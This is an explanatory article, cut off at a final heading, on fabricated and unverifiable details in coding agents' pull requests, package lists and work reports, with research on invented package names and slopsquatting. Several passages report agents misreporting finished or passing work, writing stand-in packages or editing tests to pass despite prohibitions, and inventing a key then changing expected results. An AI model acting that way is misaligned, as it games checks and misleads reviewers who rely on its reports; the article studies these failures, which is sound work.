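# Fabricated and unverifiable content in AI-generated code and metadata

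## What counts as fabricated or unverifiable in a code change

A coding agent is a language model that edits files and runs commands to complete a software task with little or no step-by-step direction. It works inside a harness, the program that gives it the task, runs the commands it requests and returns the results. Coding agents also write metadata, which is text and fields that describe code or data. They name the packages a program needs, cite links and version numbers, fill in dataset records, and tell people what they changed and whether it worked. Some of this metadata is false, or has no evidence behind it that a reader could check, but reads well enough to pass a quick review.

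### How a change gets from an agent into a project

Software teams keep their code in a repository, a store of files with a history of every edit. GitHub, a company that hosts repositories, offers an agent called Copilot cloud agent. In the typical process described in GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent*, a developer gives the agent a task, often an issue, which is a numbered entry in the project's list of faults and requests. The agent works in its own temporary environment, where it reads the code, edits it on a branch (a separate line of work within the repository) and can run the project's tests. It saves its edits in batches called commits and writes a short message for each.

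An agent's trajectory is the recorded sequence of its messages, commands and results. GitHub puts a link to the session logs in every commit message that Copilot writes, so a reviewer can look up what the agent did. But when an assistant runs inside a developer's editor, there is no record of a session's decisions unless someone commits them.

The agent submits its work as a pull request, a proposed code change for other people to review. A pull request consists of a written description and a diff, the exact list of lines added and removed. According to GitHub's *Pull requests*, the reviewer sees the description and discussion in one tab, and the commits, automated check results and diff in others. If the reviewer asks for changes, the agent edits the code and replies. It also updates the title and description to match, a feature GitHub announced in *Copilot coding agent keeps pull request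 titles and bodies up to date* (2025).

Continuous integration (CI) is a service that builds and tests each proposed change automatically, outside the author's control. Its results appear on the pull request as status checks. According to GitHub's *Status checks*, a project can require certain checks to pass before anyone merges the change into the main code. When Copilot opens a pull request, the automated workflows do not run until a person with write access approves them, so the description may report passing tests before CI has run anything.

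Before a merge, the agent may have written code comments, entries in the file that lists the project's packages, commit messages, a pull request title and description, replies to reviewers and a closing summary. Its work report is its own account of what it changed, ran and established. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026) calls the description the primary channel through which agents communicate changes to human reviewers. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) points out that agents also depend on these records when a long task runs over several sessions, because the agent that resumes the task works from what the previous one left. A false statement in that record can carry over into later work.

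### Fabricated, unverifiable, or something else

A detail stated in a code change is fabricated if the available record contradicts it, such as a reference to a package or function that does not exist, or a report of a test run that never happened. It is unverifiable if the record neither supports nor contradicts it. Neither term implies an intent to deceive.

The distinction comes from research on machine-written summaries. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) gives the example of a news text that dates the approval of the first Ebola vaccine to 2019. A summary that gives the year as 2021 contradicts the text. If a summary adds that China has begun trials of a COVID-19 vaccine, the text neither supports nor contradicts the addition, which may well be true.

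In a code change, the "source" is whatever record bears on the statement: the repository, the issue list, the CI logs, or the trajectory. Yang and colleagues apply the same split to work reports. They separate claims that the evidence contradicts from claims that go further than the evidence, and note that an unsupported claim is not necessarily false. One agent in their data ran a code checker called Biome but kept only the lines of output containing the word "Checked", then reported "All clean." The remaining line showed only that a check had run. A later check found a formatting error, which shows that a claim can be unverifiable at first and turn out to be false once a fuller record exists.

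*Refusing the Impossible* (Dasu, Kundu and Tan, 2026) proposes a test for distinguishing fabrications from ordinary bugs: could a perfect debugger repair the code without changing what it depends on? A sorting routine that splits its list one position too far along has an ordinary bug, because the algorithm is real and the debugger can move the boundary. But if a program imports `torchtext.secure_tokenizers`, a module that does not exist, the only fix is to replace the import with something real.

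The boundary between hallucinations and other bugs is unclear. According to *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (2025), most bug categories in AI-written code also occur in human code, and hallucination can overlap with many of them. Researchers also define hallucination differently. *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation* (2026) excludes syntax errors, which it likens to bad grammar, but counts passing the wrong type of data to a real library. *A Systematic Literature Review of Code Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) includes syntax errors in one of its hallucination categories. Hallucination rates from different papers are therefore hard to compare.

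An outdated fact differs from a fabricated one because it was once true. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model whose training data ends in September 2023 and which gives Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics. Paris has hosted the Games since, but *HalluLens* does not count the answer as a hallucination, because it agrees with what the model learned. A reviewer cannot search a model's training data, but can apply a similar test using public records. Suppose a description lists version 4 of a library as the newest release, but version 5 came out last spring. The package registry, a public index from which people install software by name (PyPI for Python, npm for JavaScript), will usually have a release history showing that version 4 was once the newest. It will have no such history for a version that nobody published.

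A statement that work is incomplete is neither fabricated nor unverifiable if the record supports it. For example, "I could not run the integration tests because no database was available" is accurate if the trajectory contains the failed attempt. Accurate reporting is separate from task success, since an agent can describe a failure correctly or finish a task and misdescribe how it did so.

### False details beside working code

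An agent's report on a code change can be false even when the tests pass. In one session that Yang and colleagues examined, an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed a branch to the server and reported "Done." It had done all of those things, but it had pushed to the main repository, while the pull request it was supposed to update tracked a branch in a contributor's separate copy. The pull request was therefore not updated, and no test of the code could have detected that.

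In a similar laboratory finding, Dasu and colleagues reported that when models responded to impossible programming requests with invented content, 43% of those responses contained code that would compile and run, and were wrong only in the comments or explanation. Because the requests were designed to be impossible, that figure is no guide to everyday work. For ordinary pull requests, *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) found consistently high similarity in meaning between agents' descriptions and their diffs. This is reassuring about the overall content of the descriptions, but it is little help in judging a claim such as "all tests pass", because a test run leaves nothing in the diff to compare with the claim.

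### An example pull request

Everything in the following example is invented, including the package and the numbers. An accounting program exports invoices as spreadsheet files, and an agent proposes to replace the export code. Its description reads:

> This change replaces the old export library with the npm package `ledger-csv-stream`, version 2.3.1, and closes #418. The settings follow the package's guide to large files (link). The change also addresses the security advisory on the old library (advisory number). All tests pass. The change fixes the cut-off exports that users reported.

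A dependency is an outside package that a program needs to run, and a security advisory is a published notice of a weakness in a package. The description contains six statements that a reviewer might want to check.

| Statement | Record that would settle it | Can a reviewer see that record in the diff? |
|---|---|---|
| The change adds `ledger-csv-stream` 2.3.1 as a dependency | The npm entry for that name and version | No. The diff has the line naming the package, but not the npm entry |
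| It closes issue 418 | The text of issue 418 | No |
| The settings follow the package's guide | The linked page | No. The diff has the settings, but not the page |
| An advisory covers the old library | The advisory's entry, with the package and versions it affects | No. The diff has only the removal of the library |
| All tests pass | The CI log for the latest commit | No. The diff may contain tests, but not a run of them |
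| The change fixes the fault users reported | A run that reproduces the fault before the change and not after it | No |

An npm entry establishes that a package exists but does not show that it is safe. An attacker may have created the package after noticing that models tend to invent that name (a practice known as slopsquatting). GitHub's *Dependency review* describes a fuller view of the changed files, with release dates, the number of projects that use each package and any known vulnerabilities. A three-day-old package with no other users would stand out in that view but look like any other line in the plain diff.

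A wrong issue number can close an unrelated issue. According to GitHub's *Linking a pull request to an issue*, a word such as "Closes" before the number makes GitHub close that issue automatically when someone merges the pull request into the default branch. If issue 418 is really a request for larger fonts, that request disappears from the list of open issues. A program can confirm that the documentation link leads to a real page, but someone still has to read the page to learn whether it recommends these settings.

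An agent can cite a security advisory correctly and still rely on an entry that GitHub has never vetted. GitHub's *Global security advisories* distinguishes the advisories GitHub has reviewed from unreviewed ones, which it publishes automatically from the National Vulnerability Database, a US government catalogue. GitHub does not check the unreviewed advisories for validity or completeness, and they are the large majority. Help Net Security's *In GitHub’s advisory pipeline, some advisories move faster than others* reports on a study of 288,604 advisories from 2019 to 2025, of which 23,563 (about 8%) had completed GitHub's review.

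"All tests pass" does not specify which tests ran, on which version of the code, or where. The agent may mean a run in its own environment, which a reviewer can check in the trajectory. For a CI run, the reviewer needs the log as well as the green mark, because GitHub reports a skipped job as "Success" and anyone with write permission can set the state of a status check. The log is not kept forever, and GitHub archives data on checks after 400 days and deletes it ten days later. Someone who audits the change two years later may therefore be unable to verify a statement that was once checkable.

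The claim about users' cut-off exports is probably the hardest of the six to settle. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that tried to repair a program with missing database tables. It added code to create the tables and reported that they would now exist when the program needed them. The user restarted the server and got the same errors, because the new code called a routine that discarded every database command that began with a comment, and all of them did. The repair would have looked sensible to someone reading the diff. In the invented example, unless someone has reproduced the cut-off exports, the record at the time of merging neither supports nor contradicts the claim, so it remains unverifiable even if the fix works.

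### Kinds of evidence

Several kinds of evidence bear on how often agents write such content and whether anyone notices. Theoretical work predicts errors from how developers train and score language models. Given its assumptions, it can explain why a problem persists, but it cannot measure how often a working agent invents package names.

Controlled experiments can isolate a single behaviour because the researchers set the task and know the right answer. Dasu and colleagues wrote 270 requests that no program could satisfy, and paired them with 91 solvable requests that differed by a small edit. Any attempted solution to an impossible request must be ungrounded, whereas a failed test on a solvable one may mean either a bug or an invention. The solvable requests also reveal whether a model refuses everything. The design is less realistic, however, because developers do not usually ask for impossible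 things.

Records of real use, such as logs and public pull requests, are realistic but make causes hard to establish. Gong and colleagues analysed 23,247 pull requests by five agents and found that projects accepted those with badly mismatched descriptions less often. They call this an association. An agent that fails at its task might produce both poor code and a misleading description, and reviewers might be reacting to the code. How researchers select the records also matters. Yang and colleagues built their catalogue of false claims from cases where a user objected and the agent then admitted the problem. These cases show what kinds of error occur but leave out errors that nobody noticed, so the researchers drew a separate random sample to estimate frequency.

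A close study of a single incident, or case report, can prove that something is possible and trace how it happened, but it can't show how common it is. Surveys and interviews record what developers believe, prefer and remember doing, which may differ from what they actually do.

### Precision and recall

Studies of automatic checkers usually report precision, the share of a checker's alarms that are right, and recall, the share of real errors that it flags. Dasu and colleagues used a language model to judge whether responses contained invented content, and compared its verdicts with human labels on 138 responses. Humans found invented content in 45 of them. The model flagged 42 of those and raised five false alarms, so its recall was 42 out of 45, or 93%, and its precision was 42 out of 47, or 89%.

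Precision depends heavily on how common the errors are. Suppose the same judge, making mistakes at the same rates, examined 1,000 responses of which only ten contained inventions. It would catch about nine of the ten but also raise about 53 false alarms among the other 990, so precision would drop to roughly 15%. A checker that does well on a test set full of errors can therefore raise mostly false alarms in a project where errors are rare.

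A checker can also be weak on both precision and recall. Gong and colleagues scored pull request descriptions with simple rules, such as whether a pull request that mentions tests changes any test files. Compared with human labels on 600 pull requests, the score had 74% precision and 55% recall, so about a quarter of the descriptions it flagged were false positives, and it missed nearly half of those that people had judged misaligned.

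## Why agents invent details and why review can miss them

Most theories of why language models invent details are about models answering factual questions from memory. A coding agent can also look things up, and it reports on its own work, so these theories explain some of its errors better than others.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the most developed account of why models invent details. It argues that models guess at facts they rarely saw in training, and that the usual way of grading models rewards these guesses. The paper supports the first claim with a mathematical proof about an idealised setting, and the second with a simple proof and an inference about how developers respond to scores.

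### Guessing at rare facts

Developers first train a model, called a base model, to predict the next word in a very large collection of text. The base model seldom makes spelling or grammar mistakes, because both follow patterns that recur throughout the text. Birthdays follow no such pattern, so the model cannot infer one that the text never mentions. It will still supply a date, because the text contains many sentences in which a date follows "was born on".

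To turn this into a bound, Kalai and colleagues compare writing a statement with an easier task, judging whether a given statement is valid. Imagine a test in which half the statements are valid ones from the kind of text the model trained on, and half are errors picked at random. Any language model can take this test if we count a statement as "judged valid" whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. They prove that

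error rate when writing ≥ 2 × (error rate on the test) − |V|/|E| − δ

where |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, compares the model with real text: it is the difference between the total probabilities that the two give to statements above the threshold. Both subtracted terms are small for birthdays. There are 364 wrong dates for every right one, and standard training pushes δ towards zero, because a model with a large δ could improve its predictions just by rescaling its probabilities. So a base model that can't tell true birthdays from false ones has to write false ones.

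A second theorem gives a rough lower bound on a base model's error rate. When each question has one correct answer, chosen at random, the error rate is at least roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. This is because many facts seen once suggest many more that the text never mentioned. Kalai and Vempala proved an earlier version, without prompts or "I don't know" answers, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023).

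Controlled simulations provide some support for this. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, found that the rate of false statements rose roughly linearly from near zero as the share of one-off facts grew. They also gave extra weight to about 6% of the training examples, which increased δ-type mismatches and in some cases halved the false statements. This is consistent with the theorem, which only rules out models that are both accurate and well matched to their training text.

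How much of this applies to code depends on the detail. The text of issue 418 in a private project is like an unlisted birthday, because nothing in the model's training would reveal it. A popular package's name appears in many files, so the bound implies little about it. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a peer-reviewed successor paper, discusses a similar puzzle about books and articles. Models are well known for inventing titles, even though web pages, CVs and reference lists repeat most real ones many times. The paper suggests that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would. The same may be true of package names, but that is conjecture.

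### Grading that rewards a guess

Developers train a base model further to make it useful and to reduce its errors, so the theorems above do not directly apply to a released model. Kalai and colleagues attribute the remaining guesses to how benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, award points. Most give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right scores a tenth of a point on average and "I don't know" scores nothing, so abstaining never raises a model's expected score, however unsure the model is.

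"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten influential benchmarks and found only one that gave any credit for expressing uncertainty. SWE-bench, a set of 2,294 programming problems taken from GitHub issues, gave none. It runs tests on the model's proposed code, so a wrong patch scores the same as a statement that the model could not find the fault.

The 2026 paper also measured the effect on 4,326 factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, because it declined to answer most of the rest. A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first, although it made more than three times as many errors.

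In another experiment, each of four models answered every question twice and withheld its answer if the two disagreed. For GPT-5, this cut wrong answers from about 44% to 14%, but correct answers also fell from 49% to 42%. Accuracy fell for all four models, so a developer who cared mainly about accuracy would have reason to reject the change.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for errors in the question itself. If a wrong answer loses three points and a correct one earns one, guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 75% likely to be right. When penalties were stated this way, checking for consistency improved the scores of all four models. The experiments changed the questions and the scoring but not the models' training, so they did not test whether the pursuit of benchmark scores has made released models guess more, though that is a plausible inference.

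### Reports that sound finished

A related hypothesis is that training encourages agents to overstate what they have finished. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, studied 20,574 real sessions and found that agents often claimed to have completed work that was partial or unverified. They offer as "one explanation" that training rewards correct code and responses that sound complete, while honest reporting is harder to measure. For example, if an automatic test scores an agent's code and nothing checks its closing summary, the agent can write "all cases handled" when it has handled most of them without lowering its score. If a model scores the summary without checking it against the record of the session, the false version may even score higher.

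The session logs can't confirm this, because they contain no information about training. Tang and colleagues could not determine a cause in about 48% of the episodes of inaccurate self-reporting. Yang and colleagues also treat the hypothesis as untested and suggest training agents with feedback on individual claims while keeping the tasks fixed.

In Qwen-AgentWorld, a model that simulated the results of an agent's commands learned to add assurances of success, which raised its scores from a model judge without making its predictions more accurate. But confident wording does not sway every judge. In another experiment, fixed persuasive text that contained nothing about the task won less than 1% of comparisons.

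The closest direct test concerns academic and legal citations. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) examined whether models invent references because training rewards answers that look well sourced. The study put 900 questions to openly available models at successive stages of training. Some questions had well-known sources, some had real but obscure ones, and some had none. If models invent references only because they can't recall real ones, they should behave much the same on questions with obscure sources as on questions with none, since they can rarely produce a correct reference for either.

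The rate of invented citations rose from 4.8% in base models to 56.7% after further training. Asking for citations also raised the rate sharply in the further-trained models, more than asking for a longer answer did, but not in base models overall. However, Naboulsi had predicted that further training would raise fabrication most where it was most tempting, and this did not happen. Models that have learned to follow instructions might also supply citations simply because someone asked for them. Naboulsi's verdict on the reward explanation is "possibly, but not proven". If instruction-following is the cause, a pull request template that requires a documentation link could encourage invented links too.

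Another conjecture is that agents describe a plan that they only partly carried out. An agent usually lists its steps before editing, and that list is still in its context when it writes the report. One agent in Yang and colleagues' data reported adding a tooltip in seven places. It had written the shared tooltip component and imported it into the file for a chart button, but never attached it to the button. The report matches the intended change better than the actual one. A miscount or an overlooked file would produce the same report, though, so cases like this are only suggestive. A better test would use the plans recorded in trajectories to check whether false claims tend to match steps that the agent planned but skipped.

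### Whether invention is inevitable

In *Incentives or Ontology?*, Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) reject the view that grading explains why models invent details. They argue that a transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, only continues patterns in text and cannot detect when a statement lacks a basis in fact. They say a low probability for a word means that the word lacks precedent in the training text, not that the model is aware of its ignorance. On this view, even "I don't know" is a learned phrase, and better grading can change how often a model uses it but can't teach the model when to use it.

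Their evidence comes from a system they call a Licensing Oracle, which checks a model's claims against a structured store of facts and blocks any that fail. They report that it prevented all false answers in their tests. This is good evidence that outside checks work when the store contains the relevant facts, but it does not show that only outside checks can work.

Ackermann and Emanuilov were responding to the 2025 paper by Kalai and colleagues, which disputed earlier claims that invention is inevitable and argued that it is inevitable only for base models. A program with a database of answers and a calculator could answer the questions it covers, respond "I don't know" to everything else, and never invent anything. The GPT-5 result also counts against the stronger form of the objection. The model withheld its answer when its two attempts disagreed, and roughly four in five of the withheld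 answers would have been wrong. The model's consistency was therefore evidence of whether it was right, even without an outside source. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites earlier evidence that larger models can estimate fairly well whether their answers to multiple-choice questions are correct. None of this makes a model's self-assessment reliable enough to replace a check against the record, and the two sides largely agree on that.

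### What changes when an agent can look things up

An agent with access to a package registry does not need to remember whether a package exists, so rarity in training no longer explains an invented name. The agent either did not run the lookup or did not use its result. Kalai and colleagues point out that all-or-nothing grading still rewards guessing when a search finds nothing. Some claims cannot be looked up, such as a claim that a change will fix a fault nobody has reproduced.

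An agent can make a false statement even after a successful lookup. One agent in Yang and colleagues' study pushed a fix and reported that the live service was "deployed and healthy". It had a real result showing that the service was healthy, but the same result showed that the service was running an older version of the code. The new version had not started. Another agent reported that a list of pending tasks had grown from six to 14, when it could have counted the files in the directory and found ten.

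### Errors outside the reader's view

A reviewer can catch some false statements by comparing them with the rest of the pull request. If a description mentions a change to `export.py` and the diff does not touch that file, an attentive reader may notice. But if the description names a package that does not exist, the text and the diff look the same as they would if it did. A person or model that reviews only the pull request therefore cannot tell whether the package exists, even by reading more carefully.

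A reviewer might happen to remember that an invented package doesn't exist. But a model that reviews from memory may find the package's name plausible for the same reason that the first model wrote it.

Other errors are visible in principle but take work to find. Yang and colleagues describe a report that a function filtered out certain sessions before showing a list. The function contained a filter and the tests passed, but under one condition the program skipped the step that gathered the sessions to exclude, so the filter did nothing. Unlike with the missing package, a reader with the code could have found this error, but only by following the program through that case.

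### How small error rates add up

A low error rate per detail can still leave many changes with an error somewhere. If a change contains n details and each is false with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one is false is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each detail has a 2% chance of being false, the chance that at least one of 20 details is false is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. For 50 details, it is about 64%. To keep the chance below 5% for 20 details, the error rate per detail would have to be about 0.25%. These rates are illustrative.

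Real errors are probably not independent. Of the 162 reports in which Yang and colleagues found a false or unsupported claim, 100 contained more than one, though differences in report length may explain some of this clustering. At a given error rate, clustering concentrates the errors in fewer changes. In the extreme case where a change's 20 details are either all true or all false, a 2% error rate affects only 2% of changes, but the average is still 0.4 false details per change.

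### When two reviewers miss the same error

Adding a second reviewer helps less if both tend to miss the same errors. Let a be the share of errors that the first reviewer misses, b the share that the second misses, and r the correlation between their misses. The share that both miss is

ab + r√(a(1−a)b(1−b))

The formula follows from the definition of correlation. The first term is the joint miss rate for independent reviewers, and the second is the increase from both reviewers tending to miss the same errors. If each reviewer misses 40% of errors, the joint miss rate is 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% when the misses are independent. With r = 0.5, it is 16% + 0.5 × 24% = 28%. The table applies the formula to 100 errors, again with invented miss rates.

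| Correlation (r) | Errors both reviewers miss | Errors only the second reviewer catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 24 |
| 0.25 | 22 | 18 |
| 0.5 | 28 | 12 |
| 1 | 40 | 0 |

A correlation of 0.5 can arise even if the reviewers work separately and share only the material they review. Suppose 25 of the 100 errors concern records outside the pull request, so both reviewers miss all of them, and each reviewer independently misses 20% of the other 75. Each then misses 25 + 15 = 40 errors, and both miss 25 + 3 = 28, as in the table's third row. A third reviewer of the same kind would reduce the number that everyone misses only to about 26. To get below 25, someone has to consult the records outside the pull request.

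## Experiments on invented package names, links and descriptions

Invented package names are the easiest fabrications to count, because a registry lists every package people can install from it. Researchers can ask a model thousands of programming questions, collect the package names in its answers and look each one up. They can check links and function names in a similar way, though the records are less complete. Descriptions are harder to check, because someone has to judge whether the evidence supports each statement.

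### The 2024 baseline

*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024) was the first large study of package hallucinations, which are references to packages that do not exist in the registry. The researchers asked 16 models for Python and JavaScript code and collected 576,000 answers. About half of the questions came from Stack Overflow, a programming Q&A site, and a model wrote the rest from descriptions of popular packages.

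A model's answer does not always list the packages it needs, so the researchers collected names in three ways. They took names from install commands in the answer, asked the model which packages its code required, and asked it which packages the original question called for. They then checked the names against complete package lists from PyPI and npm.

The models gave 2.23 million package names, counting repeats, and 19.7% of them did not exist. The average rate was 21.7% for openly available models and 5.2% for commercial ones, all of which were OpenAI's. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, 3.59%. The rate was higher in JavaScript answers (21.3%) than in Python answers (15.8%).

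Many of the invented names recurred. The researchers took 500 questions that had produced an invented name and asked each one ten more times. The same name came back every time in 43% of cases and never in 39%. But 81% of the invented names came from only one model. Few looked like typing errors, since only 13% were within two characters of a real package's name. Nearly 9% of the invented Python package names were the names of real JavaScript packages.

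When asked directly whether a package was valid, three of four models answered correctly more than 75% of the time. They apparently contained some of the relevant information but did not use it when generating code. Retraining one model cut its rate of invented names from 16.1% to 2.7%, but roughly halved its score on a standard programming test.

### The 2026 replication

Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, put the same questions to five newer models in April 2026. Each model answered each question once, for a total of 199,840 answers. The fourth version of the paper, from November 2026, replaces all the figures in the earlier versions.

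A program extracted names from `pip install` and `npm install` commands and from import statements, the lines that load a library. It discarded file paths, modules that come with the language and other names that could not be package hallucinations. Churilov checked the remaining names against the live registries, using two methods for each registry in two rounds about a day apart. A name counted as absent only if both methods failed to find it in both rounds. A name still counted as invented if someone registered it after the model wrote it.

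| Model | Invented share of package mentions | Python only | JavaScript only | Answers with an invented name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 4.38% | 2.04% | 2.34% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 5.13% | 1.67% | 2.75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 5.64% | 2.74% | 3.39% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 5.51% | 2.93% | 2.66% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 5.95% | 2.67% | 2.15% |

GPT-5.4-mini has the highest rate per mention but the lowest per answer. This is mainly because it gave no usable code for 31.5% of the questions, and answers without code contain no packages.

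All five rates per mention fall between GPT-4 Turbo's 3.59% and the 5.2% average for commercial models in 2024. The best models have therefore barely improved on this measure, while DeepSeek, the only openly available model in the test, has caught up with the commercial ones. However, the comparison is rough. Spracklen and colleagues had decided against using import statements because imports name modules rather than packages. The questions have also been public since January 2025, so the newer models may have been trained on them, which would lower their rates.

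Every model now produces more invented package names for Python than for JavaScript, the reverse of the 2024 result. Churilov suggests that Python's naming habits are more varied and leave more room for plausible mistakes. Invented names made up 4.8% to 5.4% of mentions for questions that a model had written and 2.3% to 3.1% for questions from Stack Overflow.

A request that already contains an invented name can have a much larger effect. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (Djire, Barr and colleagues, 2026) tested eight small, openly available models and found that putting made-up package names in requests raised the rate of invented packages by as much as 45 percentage points. Larger models may resist this better, but a wrong name in an issue or an old document could plausibly mislead a coding agent in the same way.

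### Names that all five models invent

Churilov found 104 names that all five models had invented, 88 for Python and 16 for JavaScript. These names make up less than 5% of the 2,282 distinct invented names in the study, but about 42% of all mentions of invented names. Just over half of the 104 differ by a single character from a registered package.

One possible cause is that tutorials and documentation refer to some packages by informal names, and AI companies train their models on much the same text. If so, a reviewing model from a different company may miss the same invented names. The experiment did not test this, since it measured only what models write.

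### When correct code counts as an invention

Earlier versions of the paper reported 127 shared names. When Churilov rechecked the stored data, the old method gave 139, and 35 of those failed the new checks. Of the 35, 26 came from correct import statements.

In Python, the name in an import statement can differ from the name of the package. For example, code that uses the package `opencv-python` contains the line `import cv2`. The earlier versions looked up import names in the registry as if they were package names, so they counted some correct code as invented when the registry had no entry under the import name. Of the other nine names, five belonged to packages that already existed, one was an extraction error, and the status of three was unclear.

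The same corrections lowered each model's overall rate by about a fifth. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the count of invented mentions fell from 1,394 to 1,098. Of the 296 mentions removed, 189 were import names, 51 were packages that existed when the model named them but were missing from the older lists, and 44 were names that no registry would accept.

Some errors of this kind probably remain, because the table Churilov used to match import names to packages covers only about 1,157 common names. Rarer mismatches are still counted as invented packages, which could explain part of the gap between Python and JavaScript.

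Four of the 104 shared names begin with `@ember/`. *Slopsquatting* (Schipper, 2026) points out that these are valid imports in Ember, a JavaScript framework that supplies them inside its main package. A model can therefore import them correctly, but it makes a mistake if it tells the user to install one.

Djire and colleagues found a related error in how earlier studies counted invented package names. Modules such as `math` and `json` come with Python and aren't listed in the registry, so studies that simply looked names up there counted them as invented. This inflated the rates for Python by up to 9.4 percentage points. The 2026 replication was not affected, because none of its suspect names were modules of this kind.

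A missing registry entry is evidence of fabrication only if the name should be in that registry. Automatic checks on pull requests that don't account for this could reject working code.

### Whether anyone registers the invented names

Slopsquatting, or registering a package name that models tend to invent, is dangerous because installing a package can immediately run its code with the same access as the person or agent installing it. PyPI and npm do not review first-time uploads, so a malicious package can be available before anyone has examined it. If several companies' models invent the same name, one malicious package could reach users of all of them.

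Checking only that a package exists does not remove this risk, because an attacker's package does exist. *Names Can Hurt* (Raj and Sahu, 2026) therefore adds a second check on the package's metadata.

An accident made it possible to test whether publishing invented names encourages people to register them. Churilov sent the list of shared names privately to PyPI's security team and to Socket, a security company, on April 29, 2026. The list became public by mistake the next day and stayed public until November 7. By then, people had registered one of the 104 published names and 24 of the 2,178 unpublished ones, about 1% of each group.

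All five models invent the published names, unlike the rest. For a fairer comparison, Churilov used unpublished names that four of the five models had invented, and compared names of similar length and frequency. People had registered none of the 87 published names and two of the 101 unpublished ones. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of publication on registration runs from a fall of 6.9 percentage points to a rise of 2.5.

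This is weak evidence about publication in general. The archived copy of the list had only 20 downloads, so it may have reached few people. With so few names, the study could reliably detect only a large effect, such as a rise from 1% to about 10.5%.

The overall 1% is more useful, as an estimate of how often people register invented names within about six months. It does not measure how many of those people were attackers, because researchers and defenders also reserve names, and Churilov did not inspect what was in 22 of the 25 packages. At least one package contained malware, which npm removed. The models also suggested at least 23 names of malicious packages that the registries had previously removed.

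### Agents that can query a registry

The main limitation of these experiments is that they tested single responses from models that could not look anything up. A coding agent that tries to install a nonexistent package will normally get an error and can choose another. The 3.6% to 5.0% range therefore does not measure how often an agent's finished work contains an invented package.

Agents also add new packages fairly rarely. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2025) examined 26,760 pull requests by agents. The agent imported a library in 29.5% of them but added a new dependency in only 1.3%.

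Schipper, a software developer, searched the logs of 135 agent sessions run on one machine in August 2026 and found 121 install commands with 34 different package names. All but one were in the registries, and the exception was Schipper's own unpublished package, so the agents had invented none of the names. This is only an illustration, because even if 4% of names were invented, a random sample of 34 would contain no invented names about a quarter of the time.

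Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026), in *YUL*, tested newer models in agents that could query registries. They measured outdated package versions rather than invented names. They gave 60 programming tasks to two agents, one running Claude Opus 5.5 and the other DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Each task asked for a feature without mentioning any package. In runs where the agent added the expected package, it specified an outdated version 29% of the time with Opus and 39% with DeepSeek.

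Outdated versions are not fabrications, and the agents sometimes chose one deliberately to suit an older system. But the errors clustered where the agents relied on memory. Every run had an outdated version for GitHub Actions, a service for automating builds and tests, where the agents typed the version themselves. No run had one for PyPI or npm packages, for which the agents mostly used commands that fetch the latest version. Access to a registry seems to help only when the agent uses it. The tasks involved very popular packages, so they were unlikely to produce many invented names.

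An agent may also build a fake package when it finds that it cannot get the real one. Matter (2026), in *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents*, gave agents programs whose tests needed a package the agents could not obtain, such as one on a private server. The tests could pass only if the agent wrote a stand-in for the package or changed the tests. With no rule against this, an agent running Qwen3.5 Plus did so in all 16 runs. When the instructions prohibited stand-ins, it still did so in 15 of 24 runs.

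In a separate test, an agent that lacked a secret key invented one, then changed the expected result to match it. A prohibition worked better when the agent also had a clear way to stop and report the problem. Matter built a simpler harness to test this, and neither of two models cheated in any of 16 runs. Like results from other deliberately impossible tasks, these do not measure how often agents cheat in everyday work.

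The false statements that agents with tools make may rarely be about simple facts they can look up. *ResearchEnvBench* (2026) examined what agents reported after setting up research software. Three of the four agents made a total of 54 false statements, 51 about what the software was ready to do and three about file paths or versions. These agents had often inferred from the installation logs that something worked, without running it. The fourth agent, Codex, made four false statements and often left a field blank when it was uncertain.

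### Invented functions

A program can also call a function that a real library does not contain. *LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov and colleagues, 2026) tested models' knowledge of three popular Python libraries across 29 versions. It used a record of the public functions in each version to separate three kinds of error: a real function that was the wrong choice, a function from a different version, and a function that had never existed.

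The models, which included GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, worked without tools. Their most common error was to choose a real function from the right library that was not the one required, so checking only that a function exists would miss most of the errors for these libraries. Invented functions may be more common in obscure libraries. Including relevant documentation in the prompt raised accuracy by 10 to 20 percentage points, but stating only the library's version made no measurable difference.

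Using a model to check whether a function exists can introduce new errors. In a small test in *Hallucination Inspector* (2026), half of the calls that a model flagged as invented in one set of programs were valid, and the model missed eight invented calls. A checker that did not rely on a model's judgement flagged no valid calls, but it also missed some invented ones. Neither experiment covers commit hashes (the codes that identify saved changes) or issue numbers.

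### Invented web links

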